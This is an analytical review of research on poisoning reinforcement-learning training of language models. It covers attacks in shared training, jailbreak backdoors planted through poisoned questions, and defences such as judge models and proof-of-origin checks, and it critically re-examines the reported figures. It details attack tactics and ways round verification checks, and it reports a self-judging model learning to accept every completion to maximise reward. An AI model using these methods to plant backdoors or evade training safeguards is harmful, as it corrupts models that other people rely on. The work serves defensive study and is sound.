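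An attacker in vertical training controls every completion in a group, but a group made up entirely of correct poisoned solutions teaches the model nothing. Blagoev and colleagues therefore reason that the attacker should make about half of each group fail on purpose, so that the poisoned solutions score well by comparison. A verifier that scores each completion separately cannot detect this tactic.

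In horizontal training, the contrast comes from the honest machines' mistakes, so the attack weakens as their models improve. Blagoev and colleagues modelled this with honest rewards that vary around an average, and found that the attack was still strong when the average was 0.4. On a difficult task, models may reach that level only late in training.

On models with 3 billion parameters, the attacks' success rates still passed 50% after 20 iterations, but most attacks took longer to work than on the smaller models. The code attack did about as well as on the smaller models, and the attack on length did much better, perhaps because a larger model can sustain longer reasoning. Model size matters here mainly because it affects skill at the task. The experiment supports the idea that more skilled models are generally harder to poison, but doubling the size is a small step and doesn't show where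 poisoning would stop working.

An organiser might try withholding the reference answers, which would also stop participants from copying them instead of doing the work. Blagoev and colleagues tested this defence against the phrase attack in horizontal training and the long-reasoning attack in vertical training. The malicious machine generated several solutions to each question, took the most common answer as correct and built its poisoned completion around that answer. Both attacks worked about as well as they had with the reference answers. The method relies on the majority being right, which becomes more likely as training improves the model.

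### How far the results reach

These conditions suited the attacker because a base model of this size produces mostly incoherent text in its first iterations, so the attacker's solutions were among the few that earned any reward. Harder tasks would also keep correct completions rare, but the attacker would then have to solve the problems, whereas GSM8K comes with worked solutions.

The planted behaviours were also easy to see. Anyone who read a few outputs would notice the album title, and an ordinary mathematics test could reveal the false sum. None of the attacks used a trigger, so the experiments don't show whether an attacker could hide a behaviour from the other participants until a particular pattern appeared. To teach a trigger, the attacker would need training questions that contain it. In Amico and colleagues' system, machines broadcast questions and reference answers along with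 completions, so a malicious participant could in principle supply its own questions and answers. Blagoev and colleagues did not test this, and in their setting the questions come from a common dataset.

One attacker might be able to produce a quarter of all completions in an open network, because participants' output can vary widely. Templar Research reports that one high-end graphics processor running the standard software generated about 128 completions per six-minute window, while the network's most productive participant generated more than 7,000. This network's rewards rise faster than output, which discourages people from posing as several participants but encourages production to concentrate among fewer of them.

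Templar Research describes a live decentralised network that paid its participants and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though Blagoev and colleagues knew of no active decentralised system that paid participants. Some contributors tampered with their completions to get larger payments, not to plant a behaviour, but the altered text went into training and the completions became much shorter as a result. The operators responded by adding more checks. This is better evidence that participants will manipulate completions than any laboratory experiment, though it doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a model this way.

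The largest of these shared runs gave contributors less freedom than vertical training does. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on completions from computers that anyone could add to the network. A fixed rule assigned each contributor's questions, and validators checked the completions against the model. The organisers introduced the rule to stop contributors from picking easy questions, but it would also obstruct the false-sum attack. It would not obstruct the phrase attack, which needs no particular question, but that attack would still have to get past the other checks.

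Shared training also remains a small part of the field. Most reasoning models come from organisations that generate their own completions. Gensyn's documentation for its own network, *RL Swarm (Paused)*, lists no official training runs in progress. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reported in April 2026 that Covenant AI, the company behind the network that Templar Research describes, was leaving Bittensor, the platform that network ran on.

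### Laboratories that generate their own completions

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, exclude shared-training attacks from their study because they assume a single organisation with a trusted computing provider. Under that assumption, they call GRPO "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". If a laboratory's own model writes all the completions on machines that nobody has tampered with, no outsider can insert a phrase into them, so an attacker needs another way to get the habit into the completions.

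However, a laboratory cannot take the trustworthiness of its own machines for granted. Large training systems also separate generating completions from updating the model. LlamaRL, which Blagoev and colleagues cite, assigns the two jobs to different groups of devices. An intruder who controlled some of the generating machines would be in much the same position as the malicious participant in horizontal training. The laboratory would have an advantage over a volunteer network, because it knows which model should have written each completion and can regenerate suspicious ones.

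Some developers deliberately import completions from outside sources. Yan and colleagues mixed DeepSeek-R1 solutions from a public dataset, OpenR1-Math-220k, into each group. They filtered the solutions for length and correct answers, but a correct solution with a planted phrase would pass both the filter and the reward check. Someone who published a popular collection of worked solutions could therefore poison training runs they had no other access to.

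The effect would probably be slower than in shared training, because Yan and colleagues' weighting still slows the learning of very improbable tokens. It slows learning less as a token becomes more likely, so training would reinforce a phrase faster once the model had begun to learn it. Yan and colleagues were studying how to improve reasoning and did not test poisoned solutions.

Even a laboratory that uses no outside completions for reinforcement learning usually takes outside data for earlier stages. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned two successive stages, SFT and preference training, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they planted a backdoor by corrupting up to 4% of the refusal examples in SFT, but its success rate was 0% after clean preference training. Corrupting only the preference pairs, at a rate of 1.5%, gave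 a success rate of 92.8%, and corrupting both 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the pairs gave 100%.

The SFT backdoor looked harmless when tested alone but contributed to the attack once the next stage was also poisoned. A clean test result after one combination of stages is therefore weak evidence about the result after another. These experiments used preference data, which RLVR does not have, so they don't establish that training on verifiable rewards would revive a dormant backdoor.

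## Which checks stop poisoned completions

Blagoev and colleagues repeated their attacks on shared training with several defences in place, with these results:

| Defence | Injected phrase | Library import | False sum | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for moving away from the original model | Little effect | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Token-probability test | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
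| Separate judge model | Stopped | Stopped | Unlearned after iteration 50 | Not stopped |
| Trained model as its own judge | Not tested | Not tested | Not stopped | Not tested |

### Penalties and outliers

GRPO's optional divergence term gave very little protection against the phrase attack, even though it penalises departures from the model's original behaviour, such as putting an album title in an arithmetic problem about laptops. Blagoev and colleagues tested the term in horizontal training at weights of 0.01 and 0.1, which are 10 and 100 times the weight DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. It also made training worse when no attacker was present.

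The size of the penalty probably explains much of this. In the version of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, once a token has become more likely than it was in the reference model, the penalty reduces its effective advantage by at most the penalty's weight, $\beta$. If three of twelve completions pass, each passing completion has an advantage of 1.73, and a weight of 0.1 still leaves at least 1.63. A much larger weight would hold back the phrase, but it would also hold back the large changes a base model needs before it can use the tags and solve the problems.

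Another option is to discard completions with outlying rewards, as some federated-learning systems discard outlying updates. Blagoev and colleagues argued against this but did not test it. Early in training, nearly every completion fails, so the outliers are the rare successes the model needs to learn from. With a reward of 0 or 1, a poisoned solution gets the same score as an unpoisoned correct one, so no threshold can separate them. Once most completions pass, the filter would remove unpoisoned failures and keep the poisoned solutions.

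### Could the model have written this?

When every machine trains an identical copy of the model, a machine can check whether a completion it receives could have come from that model. It runs the text through its own copy in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it, and computes how likely each token was given the preceding ones. The honest models in the study always sampled from the 50 most likely tokens, so a token ranked lower than that shows that the text did not come from honest sampling.

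This test stopped the phrase and the library import. It did not stop the false sum, apparently because a language model assigns a fairly high probability to 5 after "2 + 2 =". Blagoev and colleagues report in a blog post about the study that the test caught roughly 20% of the false sums. Those that got through raised the probability of 5 further, so later false sums passed more easily. The long solutions passed because the model had written every word of them. The attacker had only picked the longest correct one from 80 attempts at each question.

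The test checks each token's rank separately, so it can pass a completion that the model would practically never write. A token can rank 40th with a probability of only one in ten thousand, and a completion full of such tokens would pass. An attacker who knew the rule could look for a planted behaviour whose tokens all rank high enough. None of the attackers in the study adapted to a defence, so the result for the phrase applies only to an attacker who doesn't expect the test.

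The method also requires participants to train identical models. If their models differed, each machine would need a copy of every other participant's model, which Blagoev and colleagues consider infeasible. An improbable completion would also no longer be suspicious by itself. The test would also reject text that developers import on purpose, such as the DeepSeek-R1 solutions that Yan and colleagues mixed into their groups.

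### A second model as judge

A judge model reads the completion instead of measuring its probability, so it doesn't matter which model wrote the text. Blagoev and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, about nine times the size of the models in training. Its instructions were to examine every sentence and calculation, write a short criticism and then answer yes or no. The verdict multiplies the verifiable reward:

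$$r = r_{\text{verifier}} \times r_{\text{judge}}$$

Here $r_{\text{judge}}$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a completion needs both a right answer and the judge's approval.

In horizontal training, a judge can reverse the poison's effect as well as block it. Suppose a group of twelve solutions contains three poisoned ones and nine honest ones, three of which are correct. Without a judge, six solutions pass, each poisoned one has an advantage of 1, and the total push on the phrase is 3. If a judge rejects the three poisoned solutions, each has an advantage of −0.58, so the total push becomes −1.73 and training makes the phrase less likely.

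The judge fully prevented the phrase and the library import. The false sum still spread until about iteration 50, after which the honest models unlearned it. Blagoev and colleagues don't explain the delay, but the advantage formula suggests a possible reason. In vertical training the attacker controls whole groups. If the judge rejects all the poisoned solutions in a group, every reward is zero, so the model isn't trained away from the false sum. If the judge accepts one of six poisoned solutions and the other eleven completions fail, the accepted one has an advantage of 3.3, and the push towards the false sum is 1.8. That is almost a third of the push when the judge accepts all six. Only the honest groups can correct the false sum, and only once some of their completions succeed.

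Blagoev and colleagues chose a yes-or-no verdict over a ranking because a base model writes mostly gibberish at first. In a ranking, a coherent solution with an album title in it would place above nearly everything else in its group.

They also measured how often different judges accept completions. Each judge assessed 100 completions from each of two attacks, four times per completion. For honest work, they used the worked solutions that come with GSM8K.

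| Share accepted | 14B, with written reasoning | 14B, verdict only | 7B, with written reasoning | 32B, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sums | 1.54% | 19.44% | 7.4% | 1.23% |
| Injected phrases | 3.75% | 86% | 38% | 37% |
| Honest solutions | 74.75% | 95% | 83.2% | 96% |

Writing out the criticism made the largest difference. Without this step, the 14B judge accepted 86% of the solutions containing the phrase, perhaps because the surrounding mathematics was correct.

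The 32B judge accepted 96% of honest solutions and almost no false sums, but it also accepted 37% of the injected phrases. Its written criticisms often didn't identify the phrase as irrelevant. Blagoev and colleagues expect larger models to concentrate on the task and overlook unrelated additions. That is a guess based on one model of each size in one family, and some of the gaps between sizes are tiny. The 14B and 32B judges differed by about one verdict on false sums.

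Blagoev and colleagues conclude that a 14B judge is sufficient whatever the size of the model in training. This seems reasonable for spotting an album title, but a judge can't spot a false step in a hard proof unless it can follow the proof. They concede that some tasks and languages may have no adequate judge.

The paper and the blog post disagree about the code attack. The paper reports that the judge prevented it perfectly, while the blog post says the researchers "did not successfully utilize this defense on code-related tasks" because code is hard to assess. The paper's result probably supersedes the post's, since the paper is more detailed and includes the judge's instructions for code, but replicating this result is more important than replicating the others.

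One weakness of judges is that their verdicts are partly random. Blagoev and colleagues found that always taking the most likely next token worked very badly, and that sampling too freely let attacks through by chance. An attacker can also write a completion to influence the judge, which Blagoev and colleagues mention as a limitation but did not test.

Long reasoning passed the judge because every step in it was correct. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to the task. The 1,024-token limit in their runs did not prevent the attack, so a useful limit would have to be much closer to the length the problems require.

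INTELLECT-2, the model trained on volunteers' computers, used a gentler mechanism, a length penalty meant to let users set how long the model thinks. Jaghouar and colleagues put a target length in each question and subtracted 0.0003 points for every token above or below it. A correct solution 2,000 tokens over the target would lose 0.6 of its 1 point. That should make the longest correct solution a poor choice for an attacker, but nobody has tested the penalty against this attack. The large model also responded slowly to the penalty, and the runs ended before it had learned to meet its targets precisely.

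### The cost of rejecting honest work

The judge that best resisted the phrase also wrongly rejected a quarter of the honest solutions. Blagoev and colleagues did not count the few GSM8K solutions in which the judge had found real errors.

When the judge wrongly rejects a solution, it counts as a wrong answer, so training makes it less likely. Random errors of this kind mainly weaken the learning signal, but if the judge tends to reject a certain style, such as terse working, the model learns to avoid that style.

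The effect is easiest to see on questions the model has mastered. When all twelve completions are right, the verifier alone gives each an advantage of zero. If the judge rejects three of them, the nine it accepts get 0.58 each and the other three get −1.73, a difference due entirely to the judge's verdicts. Verifiable rewards were meant to keep a learned model's preferences and mistakes from shaping the model in training, and adding a judge brings back some of that influence.

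One alternative is to leave rejected completions out of the update. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues), the report on the successor to INTELLECT-2, describes doing this with programs whose test environment breaks down. Doing the same with completions a judge rejects would keep honest solutions from receiving a negative advantage, but poisoned ones would no longer count as failures either, so training would be less likely to remove a phrase the models had begun to learn.

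Using a judge model doesn't always protect against poisoning. In INTELLECT-3, Senghaas and colleagues use one because their rule for mathematics often marks correct answers as wrong, for instance when the format is unusual. A 7-billion-parameter model rechecks every answer that the rule rejects, and either the rule or the judge can grant the reward, whereas Blagoev and colleagues require both to agree. The INTELLECT-3 setup can't block a poisoned solution with a correct final answer, because that solution passes the rule and never reaches the judge.

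### When a model judges its own training data

Running a 14-billion-parameter judge to protect a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes a lot of compute. To avoid this, Blagoev and colleagues had each model judge the incoming completions itself, but the false-sum attack still succeeded in their test.

In the first iterations, the models could barely solve the problems or follow the format, and their output rarely contained a yes or no. Later they gave clear verdicts, but always answered yes.

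Blagoev and colleagues explain the collapse by treating each completion as two actions, writing it and then accepting or rejecting it. The reward covers only the writing. GRPO treats an incoming completion as the model's own, so the model gains a point for accepting a poisoned solution with the right answer and nothing for rejecting it. No signal marks a completion as malicious. A model that maximises its reward therefore does best by accepting everything.

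This fits the result, although no experiment separated the two causes. A judge that is not being trained avoids the second problem, because training can't push its verdicts towards whatever raises the reward. A frozen copy of the starting model would need less compute than a 14B judge, but a base model that can't yet solve the problems would judge other solutions poorly.

### Checking where a completion came from

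Operators of open training networks have mostly built checks that a contributor ran the model it was supposed to run, rather than checks for poisoned completions. Otherwise, a contributor could earn the same payment by running a model that needs less compute.

INTELLECT-2 used a method called TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). As a model processes text, its last layer computes a long list of numbers, from which it derives the probabilities of the next token. TOPLOC records the 128 largest of these numbers every 32 tokens and compresses them into a 258-byte proof. A validator then runs the same model over the finished text and compares the numbers. Graphics processors round differently, so the method tolerates up to 38 mismatches out of 128. In the experiments, honest runs on different hardware and software never had more than 28 mismatches, while runs in which the contributor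 had secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as an order to praise tacos, had at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues expect very small changes to a prompt or a model to be much harder to detect.

Jaghouar and colleagues report that producing the proofs slowed contributors by only about 1%. Validators can check text up to 100 times faster than a contributor can generate it. They checked a random sample of submissions, usually within a minute. A contributor whose file failed was penalised and expelled.

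But TOPLOC establishes only that the right model processed the text, not that the model wrote it, a gap Ong and colleagues acknowledge. A contributor can generate tokens with a small model, run the large model over them once and submit a valid proof. The same method would work for text that a person had edited by hand, including a solution with a planted phrase.

INTELLECT-2 therefore had a second test, which checked the probability the model assigned to each token in a completion. Honestly sampled tokens mostly have probabilities near 1, while text from another model produces a second cluster near 0. This test could expose a completion that came entirely from elsewhere, but it might miss a planted five-token phrase, which makes up only 0.1% of a 5,000-token solution. Jaghouar and colleagues don't report a test with such a small insertion. The top-50 rule that Blagoev and colleagues used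 would handle this case better, because a single improbable token is enough to fail a completion, so the two tests could complement each other.

Even a perfect test of authorship would not have stopped the long-reasoning attack. INTELLECT-2 assigned the questions, but the checks that Jaghouar and colleagues describe did not limit how many attempts a contributor could make before choosing what to submit.

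Contributors could also have reported false rewards, because their own machines ran the programs that the model wrote, and the check on rewards required only that they fall within set bounds. Reporting a 1 in place of a 0 would have passed, so even unaltered text could have entered training with the wrong reward. The design left these gaps because it mainly targeted lazy or careless contributors, while the organisers owned the training machines and validators.

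### Reproducing a completion exactly

A stricter check is to generate the completion again and require an exact match, but rounding differences can prevent a match. Computers round after each addition, so adding three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Different graphics processors add in different orders, and over thousands of operations these differences can change which token the model picks.

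*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removes the problem with a software library, RepOps, that fixes the order of operations on all hardware. Verde itself is a method for settling disputes between two or more providers that do the same job. If their results differ, a referee compares their records to find the first operation on which they disagree, then repeats only that operation, using about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The result is guaranteed correct if at least one provider is honest, but if all of them collude, the referee will accept a wrong result.

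The main drawback of RepOps is that it slows generation. On a data-centre graphics processor, a Llama model with about a billion parameters took 58% longer to generate text with RepOps, and one with 8 billion took 98% longer. On an older, smaller processor, the smaller model took 218% longer. Cryptographic proofs would not require an honest provider, but they take at least 10,000 times as much computing as the work they verify. The version of RepOps that Arun and colleagues tested also worked only on single processors and in 32-bit arithmetic, whereas INTELLECT-2's contributors used a 16-bit format.

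Blagoev and colleagues argue that reproducible computation would be a perfect defence for networks of identical models, if participants also published the random seed behind each completion. Any machine could then regenerate the text and reject it if a single token differed. They left this check for future work. It should stop the attacks that use the phrase, the library import and the false sum, because all three require editing the model's output. Publishing the seed isn't enough against long reasoning, because an attacker could try 80 seeds and publish the one that gave the longest correct solution. The network would have to assign the seeds in advance, as INTELLECT-2 did with its questions.

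### Networks of different models

Proof of origin works only if a particular model was supposed to generate the completion. Gensyn's shared training has no such model, because each participant may train a different one, and Amico and colleagues suggest that people could contribute solutions too. Participants can filter what they receive, but their paper leaves filtering for networks "where trust cannot be assumed" to future work.

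The filter in the paper's controlled experiments was designed for efficiency, but it could help an attacker. Each machine discarded completions with zero advantage, then sampled from the rest. This removes honest groups in which every answer is right but keeps a poisoned group with six right answers and six wrong ones. If an attacker supplies 8 of 32 groups and half of the 24 honest groups are removed, the attacker's share of the pool rises from 25% to 40%.

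Blagoev, Ersoy and colleagues (2026) return to the problem of sharing completions between different models in *F-TIS*. Their method combines filtering with truncated importance sampling, a form of importance weighting, to keep learning stable, according to Gensyn's blog post, also called *F-TIS*. The weighting might also slow the spread of an improbable phrase, but it would probably do less against a false sum whose tokens are already fairly likely.

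Prime Intellect, which built INTELLECT-2, later trained the 106-billion-parameter INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster of 512 graphics processors instead of volunteers' machines, as Senghaas and colleagues describe. Controlling the hardware removes the need to check strangers' completions, but not the risk of an intruder. Gensyn now uses Verde in Judge, a product that evaluates models' answers with other language models. *Introducing Judge* argues that judges available only through a company's servers are unreliable because the company can change them without notice. The same concern applies to a judge that guards a training run. Reproducible computation would let participants confirm that a verdict came from the agreed judge.

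Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* states that Verde guarantees that an output came from the declared model and data, but not that the output is correct. A completion that passes this check may still contain a false sum that the model has learned, or show a behaviour that someone planted before reinforcement learning began. It may also be the model's unaltered response to a question that an attacker wrote.

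## Poisoned questions that make refusal costly

A laboratory that generates every completion with its own model, on machines it controls, may still download its questions from a public collection. The robustness that Sanderson and colleagues attribute to GRPO applies to poisoned preference labels, not poisoned questions. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor by adding 200 questions to training sets of thousands. They did not change the verifier, the algorithm or the starting model, and the model wrote all of its own completions.

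Each poisoned question ties a problem with a checkable answer to a harmful request. The aim is a general jailbreak, in which the model answers harmful requests when the prompt contains the trigger. Without the trigger, it should still refuse them, as its safety training taught it to.

### How a refusal loses the reward

The verifier looks only for the answer to the checkable problem, so a model that refuses the whole prompt gets no reward, while one that complies with all of it and solves the problem gets the full reward. Guo and colleagues describe this as giving positive rewards for harmful responses and negative rewards for refusals, but the verifier never assesses harm. A refusal scores the same as a wrong answer and is penalized only when GRPO compares it with the other responses in its group.

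Suppose that one of eight completions complies and solves the problem while the other seven refuse. The compliant completion gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each refusal about −0.4, so training makes compliance more likely. If all eight refuse, the model learns nothing from the question. The attack therefore works only on a model that already complies sometimes. Guo and colleagues found that safety-trained models do, and that they eventually answered more harmful requests as more responses were sampled.

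The attack can start working even if the model rarely complies. If 2% of completions complied and solved the problem, about 30 of the 200 poisoned questions would have at least one such completion on the first pass through the data. Guo and colleagues made five passes with eight completions per question, so the model made 8,000 attempts at the poisoned questions.

A model could also earn the full reward by solving the problem and declining only the harmful request. The attack works because the poisoned questions steer the model away from this option, so that if it refuses the harmful request, it also leaves the problem unanswered.

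Attacking through poisoned questions works for fewer behaviours than the shared-training attacks of Blagoev and colleagues, who could insert an album title because they wrote the completions themselves. Guo and colleagues can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally, and they acknowledge that their method is so far restricted to general jailbreaks.

An attacker who controls the reward doesn't need the checkable problem. In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model score how harmful each response was and used that score as the reward. With 64 harmful prompts, they raised the average attack success rate across five models from 8.9% to 96.0%. Despite the study's name, this reward is a model's judgement and not a verifiable reward. The attacker also has to run the training.

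Some independent evidence suggests that the link between problem and request matters. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on questions without reference answers and rewarded whichever answer was most common among the model's own attempts. When they added harmful requests as separate prompts, most models became safer. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, so they easily win a majority vote. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the attack success rate on one set of jailbreak prompts fell from 22% to 10%. But that model became more harmful when they put a harmful request and a reasoning question in the same prompt.

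Their attacker needed far more poisoned data, though. In most of the experiments with separate prompts, there were 60% as many harmful prompts as reasoning questions, and the models got worse at mathematics.

### Results with 200 poisoned questions

Guo and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on about 8,000 mathematics problems, 10,000 programming problems and 13,000 science questions. They trained each model once on the clean questions and once on the same questions plus the 200 poisoned ones. The harmful requests used in training did not overlap with those in the tests.

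For mathematics, the results were as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Attack success, clean training | Attack success, poisoned training | Task accuracy, clean training | Task accuracy, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.5 | 74.4 | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.6 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.2 | 64.3 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.7 | 73.2 | 21.3 | 21.2 |
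| Llama 3 8B | 10.7 | 75.7 | 37.9 | 38.1 |

Science and code gave similar results. The larger Qwen models were somewhat harder to poison. Averaged over the three subjects, attack success was 73.6% for the 3B model, 64.4% for the 7B and 62.5% for the 14B.

A developer who watched only task performance would not have noticed the poisoning. Across all models and subjects, clean training raised average task accuracy from 37.4% to 40.7%, and poisoned training raised it to 40.9%. The overall reward during training also looked normal.

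Behaviour without the trigger barely changed either. Guo and colleagues combined two tests, one of refusing harmful requests and one of answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. The average score was 31.0% after clean training and 30.8% after poisoned training. Both scores are surprisingly low for models with safety training, and the paper doesn't explain why, so the small difference between them is more informative than their level. Clean training on mathematics lowered Llama's score from 27.6% to 22.6%, and adding the poisoned questions lowered it only slightly further, to 22.1%.

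The number of poisoned questions mattered more than their share of the data. Training on the 200 poisoned questions alone gave an average attack success rate of 67.5%, close to the 69.0% from mixing them with clean data, and varying the amount of clean data made little difference. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern for poisoned documents in pretraining.

Guo and colleagues state in their abstract that "less than 2%" of the data is poisoned. This is true for science, where the 200 poisoned questions make up 1.5% of the mixed data, and for code, where they make up just under 2%. It is false for mathematics, where they make up 2.4% of the mixed data, or 2.5% as a share of the clean questions alone.

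### What the headline figure measures

The abstract also states that activating the trigger "degrades safety performance by an average of 73%", which the body of the paper describes as a rise in harmful responses. No average of the published results gives that number. The mean attack success rate is 69.0% for the poisoned models and 15.3% for the clean-trained ones, a rise of 53.7 percentage points. The 73% figure is much closer to the poisoned models' mean rate than to the increase. It may come from an earlier version of the experiments, since the introduction to the results mentions two models and the table contains five.

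Guo and colleagues sampled eight responses to each request and counted the attack as successful if at least one was harmful, so the average success rate, however it is calculated, is not the chance that a given response is harmful. If every request were equally likely to draw a harmful response, a 13% chance per response would produce the 67.1% success rate reported for the 7B Qwen model, and a 2.1% chance would produce the 15.6% reported for its counterpart trained on clean data.

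The true rate per response is probably higher than 13%, because some requests succeed several times in eight attempts. Guo and colleagues also report that this model's mean score for harmful behaviour rose from 0.05 to 0.35 after the attack. If the score is the share of harmful responses, the poisoned model gives one about a third of the time. Counting the best of eight attempts is a reasonable way to judge what a persistent attacker could get, but it overstates how reliably the backdoor works.

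### Learned behaviour or obedience

Many backdoor triggers are meaningless strings that do nothing to a clean model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports the standard check for this, in which clean models never produced the planted output, even when the prompt contained the trigger. The trigger in *Backdoors in RLVR*, however, is a long set of instructions that any model can read and follow, so some of the harmful responses might come from obeying the instructions rather than from anything the model learned from the poison.

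Guo and colleagues did try the trigger on the original 7B Qwen model, though they discuss the result only briefly. They used three public collections of harmful requests, JailbreakBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and the automatic judge that comes with each. Averaged over the three collections, the scores in per cent are:

| Judge | Original model, no trigger | Original model, with trigger | Poisoned model, with trigger |
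|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 14.0 | 23.5 | 65.2 |
| HarmBench | 19.6 | 21.8 | 55.7 |
| StrongREJECT | 14.4 | 10.4 | 37.5 |

The trigger alone accounts for 9.5 of the 51.2 points between the first and last columns, a little under a fifth, according to the JailbreakBench judge. It raised the original model's rate from 2% to 18% on the requests from JailbreakBench. The trigger alone made little difference according to the HarmBench judge, and it made the original model safer according to the StrongREJECT judge. Obedience therefore explains at most a small part of the effect, and the model did learn something from the poisoned questions.

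The main results probably overstate how much the poisoned model learned. The paper defines attack success rate as measured with the trigger present, but its figures for the unpoisoned models seem to leave the trigger out. The original 7B model's reported rate is 13.9%, which nearly equals its average without the trigger and is well below the 23.5% with it. If the trigger was left out, the comparison of 15.6% with 67.1% is between a clean model tested without the trigger and a poisoned model tested with it. The fairest control would be a model trained on the clean questions and tested with the trigger, which the paper doesn't clearly include.

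The model's learning also depended on which questions the attacker used. Guo and colleagues first tried candidate questions on other models and kept only some of them. Without the main filter, the average success rate on the 7B Qwen model fell from 65.2% to 22.6%, about what the trigger achieves on the unpoisoned model. Attaching harmful requests to mathematics problems apparently isn't enough by itself. But the attacker doesn't need access to the target model, since they chose their questions using Llama models and the attack still worked on Qwen and Mistral.

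Existing jailbreaks do damage comparable to the backdoor's on models of this kind. PAP, which rewords requests using human persuasion techniques, succeeded against the original 7B model on 76.0% of JailbreakBench requests, 62.0% of HarmBench requests and 84.2% of StrongREJECT requests. The backdoor succeeded on 59.0%, 64.5% and 72.0%. With the backdoor, the attacker doesn't have to reword each request, and combining it with PAP raised the rates to 90.0%, 72.5% and 95.5%. A backdoor would be more useful against a model that resists ordinary jailbreaks well, but the study includes no such model.

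### Backdoors planted by imitation

An attacker who can poison SFT data writes the harmful responses as well as the prompts. Guo and colleagues compared the two routes on what they label the 3B Qwen model, using 200 poisoned examples for each:

| Measure (%) | Original model | SFT backdoor | RLVR backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on the usual kinds of request | 13.9 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Attack success on unfamiliar tests | 21.7 | 38.9 | 81.9 |
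| Safety score without the trigger | 33.6 | 25.5 | 32.1 |
| General ability | 45.6 | 42.7 | 45.5 |

With SFT, 50 examples gave a success rate of 67.4% on the usual requests, about the same as 200 questions gave with RLVR. But the SFT backdoor did more damage to the model's behaviour when the trigger was absent, which would make it easier for a developer to notice.

The largest difference is on the unfamiliar tests, AgentHarm and RedCode-G. AgentHarm measures whether models that can use tools will carry out harmful tasks, and RedCode-G measures whether models will write harmful programs. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to SFT making the model memorise particular pairs of prompt and response, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens whatever harmful responses the model can already produce.

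That explanation is plausible, but the two backdoors differed in more than the training method. The SFT backdoor used a single made-up word as its trigger, while the RLVR backdoor used the long instructions. A model may well carry instructions over to a new kind of task more easily than an association with one word. The SFT runs also updated only a small set of added parameters. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would need to use the same trigger and train the same parameters with both methods.

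The table's row for the usual requests may also mix figures from the 7B and 3B models. The original model's 13.9% matches the 7B model in the main results, where the 3B model has 12.1%, but the 33.6% safety score belongs to the 3B model.

Guo and colleagues then tested four defences against both backdoors:

- RPO adds a short suffix that its designers optimised to make models refuse harmful requests.
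- Self-Reminder adds a sentence telling the model to refuse them.
- CleanGen compares the model's token probabilities with those of a second model while it writes, and replaces suspicious tokens.
- CROW briefly retrains the model on 100 clean examples to make its internal layers behave more consistently.

The last two defences cut the SFT backdoor's success rate to 28.5% and 23.5%, while the RLVR backdoor's rate stayed between 56.5% and 61.5% under all four. Guo and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning changes how the model decides, instead of creating a shallow association that a defence can erase.

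The trigger could again be part of the reason. CleanGen looks for tokens to which a clean model assigns low probability. A clean model may assign the poisoned model's response a higher probability when the trigger is a set of instructions than when it is only an odd word. The experiments can't separate this explanation from Guo and colleagues'.

### A distilled reasoning model

Because the five main models do not reason at length before they answer, Guo and colleagues also attacked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The attack success rate rose from 22.5% to 84.2% with poisoned mathematics questions and to 79.6% with poisoned programming questions. The model's accuracy in mathematics also rose, from 58.0% to 71.5%.

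They conclude that longer reasoning strengthens the attack, because the success rate was 83.0% for outputs under 500 tokens and 87.0% for those over 1,500. The difference is small, and the causation could run the other way. A detailed harmful answer is usually longer than a refusal, so successful attacks would tend to have longer outputs even if the length of the reasoning had no effect.

In other circumstances, reasoning seems to protect a model. Liu and colleagues, who rewarded harm directly, reached 91.5% on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, but only 69.7% when it reasoned before answering and the reward covered the final answer alone. The model apparently used its reasoning to consider whether to refuse. Qwen3-8B had been through dedicated safety training, whereas Liu and colleagues note that another distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 had not. The small distilled model's high rate may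 therefore reflect weak initial safety training, and it is poor evidence about large reasoning models that refuse firmly.

### Automatic judges

All of these results rest on automatic judgements of harm. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026) that accompanies the paper, Guo and colleagues report using no human annotators. Scores from their three automatic judges differ considerably. For the poisoned 7B model on the StrongREJECT requests, the success rate was 72.0% with the JailbreakBench judge and 49.2% with the HarmBench judge, while the harmfulness score from the StrongREJECT judge was 39.5%.

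*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with people. The researchers attacked four models with several methods and kept the responses that a version of the StrongREJECT judge classified as harmful. Human labellers agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses, or 22%. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other judges, including HarmBench's, did only slightly better than guessing on average. This test is hard because the selection leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly.

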